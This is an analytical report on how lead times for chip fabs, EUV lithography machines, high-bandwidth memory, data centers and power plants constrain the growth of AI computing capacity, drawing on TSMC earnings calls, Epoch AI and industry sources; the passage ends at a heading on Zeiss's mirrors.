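# Lead times for chip factories, lithography machines and power plants as limits on the growth of AI computing

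## How AI computing capacity is built, and what a lead time limits

AI computing capacity is the stock of specialized chips used to train and run AI models, together with the buildings, cooling and electricity that keep them working. It is usually measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt of capacity means the chips and equipment that together draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The computing a gigawatt delivers rises as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and its hardware, estimates in *AI data centers* that the world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

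Expanding AI computing capacity means building chip factories, the machines inside them, data centers and power plants. Each has a lead time, which is the time from a firm order or decision to build until it works at its intended output. Lead times range from a few months to about five years. They matter for forecasting AI because the capacity that opens in 2028 depends largely on what people ordered in the years before.

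### From lithography machine to grid connection

Building AI computing capacity starts with the machines that make chips. An EUV machine prints a chip's finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines commercially. They run in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, inside a cleanroom with filtered air and floors that damp vibration. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips in AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

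A wafer goes through thousands of steps in which machines deposit material, expose it to light and remove parts of it. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a wafer at the 3-nanometer generation has about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of them EUV. A new fab starts with a low yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work.

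The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. HBM comes from other fabs, mostly those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. For one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips, Patel counts about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 of memory, so nearly three quarters of the wafers are memory. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS process, joins the processor and memory chips into one unit. Server makers mount these units in racks with networking and cooling, and a data center houses the racks. Power plants supply the electricity either through the grid or directly, which is called on-site generation. A site that will use the grid must also go through interconnection, which consists of the studies, contracts and construction required before a large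 user or a power plant may connect.

Estimates of these lead times vary with the source and the starting point. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to raise output and yield from the first wafers to full production. At the American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on the builders' own projections. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI gives rough ranges for fab machines, chip purchases and power plants. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), cloud companies told Wei that they had planned their electricity supply five to six years earlier.

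| Link in the chain | What it does | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | Prints the finest chip layers | 12–18 months from order to delivery (Epoch AI), then months of reassembly and testing (Patel) |
| Fab | Houses the machines that turn wafers into chips | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to ramp (SemiWiki) |
| Processor wafer | Carries the chips that do the computing | A few months in an existing fab |
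| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor | A few months in an existing fab; about 2 years to build a new one (Patel) |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | Shorter than for a fab, for new lines (Patel) |
| Server | Makes the chips usable in a rack | About half a year for a large purchase (Epoch AI) |
| Data center | Houses, cools and connects the racks | 1–3.6 years to the first gigawatt (Epoch AI) |
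| Power plant | Generates the electricity | 2–3 years for a very large one (Epoch AI) |
| Grid connection | Brings the electricity to the site | Often several years; cloud companies planned their power 5–6 years ahead (TSMC) |

The table includes two kinds of duration. The few months for a wafer are a cycle time, the time one unit spends in production from start of work to shipping. The years for a fab are the time it takes to build new production capacity. A customer who orders chips from a fab with spare capacity waits months. When every fab is full, the order may require a new fab, which would increase the customer's lead time from months to years even though the cycle time stays the same.

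### Waiting time and yearly output

A long lead time and a low production rate limit growth differently, though both look like a shortage to the buyer. A long lead time delays the response to unforeseen demand. A low production rate, meaning the number of units or gigawatts a supplier can deliver in a year, caps what the whole industry can add, however early customers order. A supplier with a four-year lead time can still double its deliveries every year if its customers placed the orders and it expanded its factories four years ahead.

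Ordering early can keep the long lead time for electricity from delaying data centers. When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 whether power would hold up data centers, he said cloud companies had told him that they had arranged it years ago and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. That account is second-hand, and it comes from customers who want TSMC to build more. By contrast, Ambition Capital, in *The Race for the Warm Shell*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complaining that he had chips that might sit in inventory because he lacked "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for them. Both accounts can be true of different companies or different quarters, since a shortage of either chips or powered buildings limits computing capacity.

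Chipmakers were slower to react. TSMC normally adds no capacity to a chip generation once it has reached its target, but in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it would do so for its 3-nanometer generation. New 3-nanometer fabs are to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometer lines and getting more wafers from existing fabs.

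Ordering early helps the buyer, but when output is fixed, it mostly shifts the shortage to other buyers. According to Patel, Nvidia committed to 3-nanometer wafers well before Google did. When Google asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026 and said the rest would have to wait until 2027. Patel says he inferred this from supply-chain data.

A simple rule connects the two limits. A supplier's backlog is the orders it has accepted but not delivered, and a new customer at the end of the queue waits roughly

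waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ production rate.

A hypothetical turbine maker with 80 gigawatts of orders that ships 20 gigawatts a year will quote a lead time of about four years, even if it needs only one year to build a turbine. If it doubles its output, the quote falls to two years, but further expansion can't bring it below the one-year cycle time. A long quoted lead time is therefore weak evidence that the product is slow to make, since it may only mean that the supplier has not expanded.

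The rule assumes firm orders at a steady rate, but real orders are not always firm or steady. Patel describes buyers who foresaw the power shortage, bought up turbine capacity from the big manufacturers and now charge a premium for it. If a backlog includes reserved slots like these, some could be cancelled when buyers become less optimistic about demand.

Building more fabs in parallel increases the number that open each year, but each one takes just as long to build. Suppose an industry has 12 fabs under construction and each takes three years, so four open every year. If it starts twice as many, eight will eventually open every year, but the first of the extra fabs still opens three years from now. Parallel projects also draw on the same crews and suppliers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* takes the more than 5,000 people working on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas,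 and naively scales that number up to 417,000 for 100 gigawatts. By comparison, the United States has about 800,000 electricians. The same essay warns against underestimating how far supply responds to demand, and the number of workers needed per gigawatt should fall with practice, so the 417,000 figure is better read as a sign of where the next delays might occur than as a limit on construction.

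### Building for a market that does not exist yet

Lead times are much harder to manage when the market is growing fast. If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the market will be g^L times its present size when a plant with a lead time of L years opens. To keep pace, the industry must plan the projects it begins today for that later market.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. At that pace, a two-year project started today would open when total capacity is 2.6² ≈ 6.8 times today's, and a four-year project when it is 2.6⁴ ≈ 46 times today's. To sustain that growth with four-year projects, the industry would have to start building about 46 units of capacity this year for every unit that opens this year.

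No one in the chip industry is expanding that much, and one reason the industry doesn't have to is that chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew around fourfold a year, so each gigawatt delivered about a third more computing every year. If that held for the whole industry, increasing computing 2.6-fold a year would take only about 1.95 times the gigawatts each year, and the four-year multiple would drop from 46 to about 14. By Patel's rule of thumb, AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimeter of silicon, so the increase in silicon that fabs would have to deliver is closer to 14-fold.

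AI can also take capacity from other products. AI accelerators (the processors built for AI work) brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, which left a lot of phone and PC business to displace. Patel thinks AI has no more capacity to take, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. He overstates this a little, since he also expects smartphone sales to keep falling and free more memory for AI. But once AI's share reaches 100%, AI chip production can grow no faster than fab capacity.

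The exponent does the same thing to mistakes. Suppose builders plan for growth of 2.6 and the market in fact doubles every year:

| Lead time | Market they built for | Market they get | Share of capacity idle at opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6× | 2× | 23% |
| 2 years | 6.8× | 4× | 41% |
| 3 years | 17.6× | 8× | 54% |
| 4 years | 45.7× | 16× | 65% |

If builders plan for demand to grow 2.6-fold a year and it only doubles, one with a one-year lead time ends up with 30% too much capacity, which it can absorb, while one with a four-year lead time ends up with almost three times the capacity needed. Demand would fill that larger surplus in about 18 months if it kept doubling, but the surplus would remain if growth stopped. The opposite mistake, planning for 2.0 and getting 2.6, leaves supply at 35% of demand after four years, and a new fab ordered at that point takes another four years.

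Errors of this size are plausible. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who extrapolated the 2023 rate over two years would have planned for a market 36 times as large, when it actually became about 6 times as large.

Chipmakers bear the losses from overbuilding, while underbuilding mostly hurts customers, who pay more and wait longer. This makes suppliers more cautious. Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 to 56 billion on capital investment in 2026, and that doing it carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. The company forecast at the time that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. At 57% a year, revenue would grow sixfold in four years. Unless TSMC comes to earn far less per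 gigawatt, it is planning for slower growth in gigawatts than the recent trend. By July, however, it had raised its 2026 budget to $60 to 64 billion, according to a Chinese-language transcript, StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

### The critical path

A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. Most projects run many steps at once, so the sum of all the steps' durations is a poor guide to when the project will finish.

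In this example of a data center with its own gas plant, every duration is invented except the fit-out time. The building shell takes 12 months. Fitting it out with racks, power distribution and networking takes another five, based on the 150 days from finished roof to first operation that Epoch AI assumes when it dates sites from satellite images. Chips arrive six months after the order. The turbines take 30 months to arrive and six to install.

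The hall is ready at month 17 and the power at month 36, so the data center opens at month 36 and the building has 19 months of slack. Paying a contractor to work double shifts and finish the shell in eight months would leave the hall empty for longer without opening the data center sooner. The chips have even more slack, and a sensible buyer orders them late because a newer generation may be out by then.

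If the owner installs smaller gas engines in 20 months instead of waiting for large turbines, the opening moves from month 36 to month 20, a gain of 16 months. Cutting the engines' lead time further, from 20 months to 10, brings the opening forward by only three more months, to month 17, because construction and fit-out then determine the opening date. Forecasts based on removing one bottleneck tend not to account for how soon the next one limits the gain.

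### What sets the length of a step

Four things can hold a step at its length, and they respond to different remedies.

Physical processes limit how quickly some steps can be done. A wafer's layers, for example, must be added one after another. More machines let a fab process more wafers at once, but each wafer must still go through the full sequence.

Chip lead times depend on people as well as machinery, because engineers spend years designing, testing and coordinating. TSMC now begins work with customers at least two to three years in advance because its processes have become so complex. Wei said customers need two to three years of preparation to make full use of a new process in a design, then one to two years to ramp up production.

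Where a builder must wait for permission, regulation sets the lead time. In January TSMC was still applying for permits to begin its fourth Arizona fab and its first advanced packaging plant there. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by building elsewhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies plan gigawatt data centers in states such as Texas because natural gas is plentiful and there is less red tape.

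The last of the four is willingness to commit capital, which can add years before any work starts. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel estimates that AI's demand for memory took about a year to show up in prices and that manufacturers took another three to six months to start building, though nothing physical prevented them from starting sooner. The fabs then take two years to build, so little new space for machines will open before late 2027 or 2028.

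Patel thinks this reluctance builds up along the supply chain, with Nvidia building for a bit less than an AI company needs, Nvidia's suppliers for a bit less again, and some of them for half. If four suppliers in a row each cut the forecast they received by a fifth, the last would build for 41% of what the AI company wanted. Patel is not a neutral judge of whether manufacturers are too timid, because he has long been more bullish than the ones he covers and he sells his forecasts, but the memory shortage is at least one case where they were too timid.

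Real steps mix the four. A five-year wait for a turbine might consist of one year of casting and assembly and four years in a queue that exists because the manufacturer did not want to pay for a bigger factory. So the name of a step, such as "turbine delivery" or "fab construction", is a poor guide to whether anyone can shorten it.

### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in computing capacity, but the trend can continue only if the inputs are ordered early enough. Demand alone is not enough to sustain it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them.

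A single company can increase its computing capacity faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and puts the two of them plus xAI at only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If those three bought up everything that others use, their combined capacity would rise three- to fivefold, but they could do this only once. After that, their growth would depend on the same fabs and power plants as growth in the world total.

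Lead times also make the near future easier to predict. A data center that will open in 18 months already shows up in records of land purchases, permits and turbine orders, which SemiAnalysis collects as a business. Patel trusts such data for estimates over the next few years. For 2035, he says, the error bars are so large that it is hard to make an estimate at all, since almost nobody has ordered anything for that year yet.

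Long-range forecasts are harder still because AI systems may come to speed up the making of their own inputs, by designing chips, planning construction or preparing permit applications. More computing would then produce better AI, which would bring more computing sooner. The strength of this loop would depend on how much of the critical path consists of work that AI can do, because the total lead time can't be shorter than the time taken by the remaining steps (computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law). If AI cut a year from a chip's design but the fab to make it still took three years to build, the chip would arrive no earlier.

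## Building and permitting a chip factory

Wei's estimates of two to three years to build a fab and one to two years to ramp up production cover a sequence of steps, each delayed by different things. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he estimated that a new chip generation takes five to seven years in total, because engineers must first develop the process that the fab will run.

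The table below starts later, when a company with a working process looks for a site. The permit and construction times come from Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The installation time comes from TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab.

| Step | Rough duration | What it waits for | What can run at the same time |
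|---|---|---|---|
| Site, power and water | Short on a prepared industrial estate, open-ended elsewhere | Land, zoning, agreements with utilities | Design, permit applications |
| Permits | 6 months (Taiwan) to 14 months (US) before construction, design included | A design detailed enough to estimate emissions | Ordering machines |
| Foundations and shell | 13 months (Taiwan) to 24 months (US), cleanroom included | Permits, construction crews | The last six to eight months of design |
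| Cleanroom | Included above | A closed shell | Manufacture of the machines |
| Machine installation | About 9–12 months from the first machine to volume production | Clean air, power, gas and water where each machine will stand | Work on other parts of the cleanroom |
| First wafers | A few months per wafer, within the 9–12 | One working machine of every type | Installation of further machines |
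| Qualification | Weeks of tests, also within the 9–12 | Finished chips | Installation of further machines |
| Ramp | 1–2 years | Better yield, the remaining machines | Construction of the next fab |

### From an empty site to a working line

A fab needs a large plot, which must be away from highways and railways because the fab's machines can't tolerate vibration. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The power supply must also be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's fab there shut down for weeks, which cost the company more than $270 million.

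Governments can do much of this work before a company arrives. Singapore has industrial estates with roads and power already in place, and some have finished buildings with chilled water and vibration control. By contrast, GlobalFoundries had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning before it could build in Malta, New York.

Building a leading-edge fab takes 83,000 tons of steel, 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Exyte figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If one worker does 2,000 hours a year, the midpoint of 35 million hours is 17,500 worker-years. Finishing in 24 months would take an average of 8,750 people, and finishing in 13 months would take about 16,000. Only so many people fit on a site at once, so a builder in a hurry has to use night shifts.

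Crews can't finish the cleanroom until the building's shell keeps out dust and weather. They then install air filters, stiff floors, and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. A typical fab has about 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections, so crews have to make about 100,000 connections.

An apparently finished building can therefore be many months from use. TSMC reported its second Arizona fab as built in January 2026, according to SemiWiki, but Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) puts the arrival of its machines in the fourth quarter. TSMC may have spent some of that gap waiting for the machines. But Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) describes specialists in cleanroom electrical and mechanical systems as critical to opening a fab quickly, and TSMC planned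 to hire more of them in the United States.

The company has to order the machines, especially the EUV machines, long before it has a cleanroom to put them in. Shipping one EUV machine takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Crews can install machines in one part of the cleanroom while others finish the next. The factory can start processing its first wafers once the line has one working machine of every type, well before all 2,000 are in place.

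Qualification proves that the line makes chips to specification. Engineers run finished chips hot and at high voltage for weeks to see whether they fail early. Customers usually test the chips too, because the same design can behave slightly differently when made in a new fab. Installation continues during these tests, so the fab's capacity keeps growing.

### Why a wafer takes months, and how that slows the ramp

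A 3-nanometer wafer has roughly 70 lithography layers. For each one, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes and develops the film, etches or deposits material, cleans the wafer and measures the result. Each layer has to line up with those below it, so the fab makes them one at a time. If a layer takes a day and a half, including waiting, the wafer takes 105 days.

Waiting is a large part of that time. A wafer comes back to the same kinds of machines dozens of times and may have to queue at each visit. In the simplest model of a queue,

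time at a machine ≈ processing time ÷ (1 − share of the time the machine is busy).

Including the wait, a wafer spends about 3.3 times its processing time at a machine that is busy 70% of the time, and ten times its processing time at one that is busy 90% of the time. Real fabs do better than this because several machines can usually do the same step, but keeping expensive machines busy still makes each wafer take longer, even though it gets more wafers out each month.

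The months it takes to process a wafer slow down learning, because engineers often can't tell whether a change worked until they test the finished chips. Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each takes three and a half months to finish. The fab then has 70,000 wafers in progress at any time, and a flaw found in the first finished wafers may be in all the rest.

A common approximation for yield is Y = e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. In the invented example below, a new fab starts with D = 0.5, and its engineers learn enough from each full pass of wafers to remove a third of the defects.

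| Month | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 0.33 | 72% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 80% | 17% |
| 10.5 | 0.15 | 86% | 31% |
| 14 | 0.10 | 91% | 45% |

If wafers took two months to process instead of three and a half, the fab would reach the last row in month 8 instead of month 14. The example also shows why a new process suits phone chips before AI processors, since a large chip is much more likely to contain a defect. Actual AI processors have higher yields than the last column suggests, because designers include spare circuits and manufacturers can sell a chip with its faulty parts switched off.

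Engineers can learn faster by inspecting wafers partway through processing, testing short sequences of steps separately, moving urgent wafers to the front of every queue and trying many variants in a single pass. AI tools may help them pick better variants. But when one experiment depends on the result of another, they still have to run one after the other.

A chip factory can be in "volume production" when it has started many wafers but shipped almost none. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometer generation in the fourth quarter of 2025 but had no revenue from it until the second quarter of 2026, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, an article from a Taiwanese investment weekly. The generation accounted for 3% of wafer revenue in that quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC also reported that its inventory rose by seven days in the second quarter, to 87 days, mainly because it was ramping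 up 2-nanometer production.

Engineers have less to learn when a new fab copies an existing process. TSMC has made 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan for years, so its engineers in Arizona start with a working recipe and have to reproduce it on new machines. That probably helps explain how they can plan to go from installing the first machine to volume production in under a year.

### How long fabs have taken

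Companies built about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. VerWey found that these fabs took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The second column of the table gives his regional averages, and the other three give Exyte's figures.

| Region | Start of construction to start of production | Permits and design before construction | Construction to handover | Total to handover |
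|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey adds the Middle East) | 690 days (23 months) | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | – | – | – |
| United States (VerWey: all the Americas) | 736 days (24 months) | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
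| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 days (26 months) | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

The two sets of figures cover different periods. According to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, Taiwan's 19 months run from permitting and design to handover, before the fab makes anything. VerWey's figures run from the start of construction to first production, so they exclude the permitting that comes before construction and the ramp-up in output that follows first production.

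VerWey also counts only new sites, although companies such as Samsung and TSMC often expand existing ones. His sample includes only fabs that were producing by December 2020. A fab that broke ground in 2018 and took four years to start production would be missing, so his averages for the 2010s are probably a little low.

In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, a change that thirty-year averages obscure. VerWey attributes part of the slowness to regulation, but his figures can't show that because most permitting happens before the period he measures. Another possible cause is lack of practice. Companies built 55 new-site fabs in the United States in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s. In China, the number rose from 75 in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s, while the average time fell from 747 days to 675. Taiwan built about as many fabs in the 2010s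 as in the 1990s, and its average rose only from 610 days to 642. Fabs became more complex everywhere, so complexity alone is a poor explanation for the American slowdown.

In Exyte's comparison, an American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Only eight of those months come before construction starts, so the American fab would still take 30 months if permitting and design were as fast as in Taiwan. The other 11 months come from slower construction. Crews in Taiwan work around the clock, unlike those in the United States and Europe. Taiwanese crews have also built so many fabs that they can work from less detailed drawings, according to Herbert Blaschitz, Exyte's chief technology officer.

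Exyte has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells the digital planning that it recommends as a remedy. But VerWey's data show a gap close to Exyte's 11 months. In the 2010s, American fabs took 276 days, or about nine months, longer than Taiwanese ones to get from the start of construction to production.

### Permits in the United States

Exyte's figure of 14 months for the United States falls within the range that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology gave in 2017, when it reported that permits for larger fab projects could take 12 to 18 months. The council named the Clean Air Act as the main obstacle, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The act requires one permit before construction and another to operate the plant.

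State and local agencies issue most environmental permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues fewer than 5%, but it can review a state's draft, which adds time. Small local offices can also slow permitting. In Malta, New York, officials were still working out of a makeshift trailer in 2022 to process the permits for GlobalFoundries' plant.

Clean Air Act permits are especially burdensome for fabs because fabs keep changing their machines and processes, and a change can trigger a new review. In Oregon, Intel got a flexible permit that let it make any changes as long as its emissions stayed below an agreed level. It made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed federal permits, and VerWey reports that this saved hundreds of working days. The same approach could shorten a production ramp elsewhere without allowing more pollution.

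The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) separately requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions, including subsidizing a fab. Companies that took some of the $39 billion set aside for American fabs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could therefore face a federal review. The most thorough kind, an environmental impact statement, took an average of 4.5 years across the 1,276 filed between 2010 and 2018. That average is a poor forecast for a fab because it covers all kinds of federal projects, and those with smaller effects may need only a shorter assessment. A long review was still a risk for a company deciding whether to accept a subsidy. CSIS cites estimates that delay can add 5% a year to the cost of a large project, or about $1 billion a year for the $20 billion that Intel planned to spend in Ohio.

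Congress has since reduced the risk. In August 2022 it made semiconductor projects eligible for FAST-41, a program that sets a precise review timeline for each project and tracks its progress publicly. In 2024 it exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessments. Those fabs still need Clean Air Act and local permits, and Tom's Hardware considers the exemption far too little to match Taiwan's speed. That seems right, because much of the gap arises during construction.

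Permits can also go faster on a site that already has fabs. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab, and by July, according to Chen, it had begun to prepare the site. It may not have had every permit by then, because builders can often clear and level land before they have them all. But unlike a newcomer, TSMC had already taken three fabs through the same agencies.

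### Planned and actual dates

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, began building it in 2021 and started commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. The fab took roughly three and a half years from the start of construction to production, a year longer than VerWey's average for American fabs in the 2010s.

TSMC had planned to start volume production at its second Arizona fab in 2028, but in January 2026 it moved the start to the second half of 2027. In October, Wei said that production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The third fab is due to receive its machines in September 2027 and could add to output from 2028, which is also earlier than TSMC had aimed for.

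Later fabs on one site seem to go faster. Hartware, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that TSMC has cut the time it takes to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, as it became familiar with local suppliers, regulators and project management. Hartware also gives a figure of up to three years for building the first Arizona fab, which can't cover the same steps as the figures in quarters. The reported cut is therefore better evidence that construction has sped up than of how much.

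Demand also influenced the schedule. TSMC brought the second fab forward because American customers urged it to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. If TSMC could cut months from the schedule because customers asked, the old schedule partly reflected when it wanted the capacity. In July, when TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, Wei was asked when the new fabs would open and said that "the schedule will depend on the market situation".

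TSMC can move even faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another fab there, planned for the first half of 2028, according to *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (吳, 2026). That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, well under the two to three years Wei gave, so TSMC presumably already had the land and had done much of the preparation.

Micron's project in New York is one of the slower ones. The company broke ground near Syracuse in January 2026 on a site for four memory fabs and expects the first wafers by 2030, about four years later (Eastland, 2026, *Nvidia supplier Micron warns memory chip shortage to last beyond 2026*). Its first new fab in Idaho, beside its existing research center, should start production in 2027. Memory makers are cautious, as Hindustan Times' *AI Causing a Memory Shortage* also describes, so some of the wait in New York may be deliberate.

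### New sites and existing cleanrooms

The day after the New York ceremony, Micron announced that it would pay $1.8 billion for a site in Taiwan that already has a plant. It expects meaningful output there in the second half of 2027, more than two years before the date for New York. The two projects are about as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers, because the same company started both in the same week to make the same kind of product. They differ in size and country, but the existing plant in Taiwan is the main difference.

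TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer production also saves time, since the cleanroom and many of the machines are already there. But the extra 3-nanometer wafers replace 5-nanometer ones, and a company can convert only the lines it has. Buying a plant that was already busy likewise displaces chips the industry was making.

Both moves suggest that cleanroom space has become scarce. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years because the company must build and equip new cleanrooms before it can add much capacity, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis also expected use of TSMC's 3-nanometer lines to exceed 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC sends some layers to other fabs.

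The shift to AI also uses up cleanroom space in memory factories. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the ratio could approach four with the next generation, so the same cleanroom produces fewer chips. Samsung and SK Hynix expect shortages to last for years even though they are investing more, partly because more complex manufacturing delays new capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

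These sources are not all independent, since Patel, who says much the same about memory fabs, runs SemiAnalysis. TSMC told analysts in July that it did not foresee "any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". There could still be a shortage, because those plans already include the years it takes to build. Micron's purchase is the best evidence, because the company spent $1.8 billion to get a building sooner.

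The shortage of space should ease somewhat from 2027, as the first of TSMC's and Micron's new plants open. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction or planned for the next several years, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to 周. Each leading-edge fab will need its own EUV machines, so the tightest limit could then shift from space to equipment.

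## Making and installing EUV lithography machines

EUV machines are already getting scarce. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said on October 14, 2026 that the company's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). In July he still thought capacity would be enough. ASML can't close the gap quickly, because its supplier Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors for a machine, and ASML then takes months to build and test it.

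### How an EUV machine prints a layer

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Glass and air both absorb it, so the machine has to guide the light with mirrors in a vacuum. The main parts are a light source, the mirrors, a stage that holds the mask (a stencil of one layer's pattern) and a stage that holds the wafer.

Patel says the light source drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. One mirror collects the light, and others shape the beam and aim it at the mask. The mask reflects its pattern into a last group of mirrors, which shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.

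Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it, so after ten mirrors about 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left. If tiny flaws lowered each mirror's reflectivity to 69%, the wafer would get about 13% less light and need a longer exposure, which would reduce the fab's output.

The machine exposes one field of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, and then the wafer stage steps to the next field. A wafer holds about 80 fields. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, which leaves less than 16 seconds per wafer and about a fifth of a second per field. Patel puts the stages' acceleration at nine times gravity. Each layer must also land within about 3 nanometers of the one below it. Because the errors of all the parts add up, each stage has to be accurate to less than a nanometer, and ASML has to test the assembled machine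 as well as its parts.

### From order to working machine

A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine in October 2026 will probably get a delivery date in 2028, because ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 machines by July. If the machine is due to ship in March 2028, nobody needs to work on it for most of the first year after the order. ASML has to start assembling it in late November 2027, and Zeiss has to start on its mirrors months earlier.

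TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* puts the time from order to delivery at more than a year, which fits Epoch AI's 12 to 18 months. ASML's accounts suggest a similar wait. Its annual report for 2025 gives a backlog of €38.8 billion and net sales of €32.7 billion, so the backlog equaled about 14 months of sales. The sales figure includes service and upgrades, so the average wait for a machine was somewhat longer, and the backlog has grown since.

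According to Patel, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV machines' light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and mirrors come from Europe. ASML counted 5,100 direct and indirect suppliers of all kinds in 2025. Patel puts the whole chain at more than 10,000, presumably because he includes the suppliers' own suppliers.

ASML assembles and tests each machine in a cleanroom near Eindhoven. Its engineers then take it apart, ship it in three cargo planes, and rebuild and retest it in the customer's fab. Patel says only that this takes "many, many months". It probably takes no longer than the 9 to 12 months that TSMC allows for installing machines and producing the first wafers at its second Arizona fab. TSMC must expect its first EUV machines there to be running within about six to nine months. The customer accepts a machine only after it meets its specifications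 in the fab, so a machine that ASML ships late in one year mostly adds to chip output in the next.

### Zeiss's mirrors

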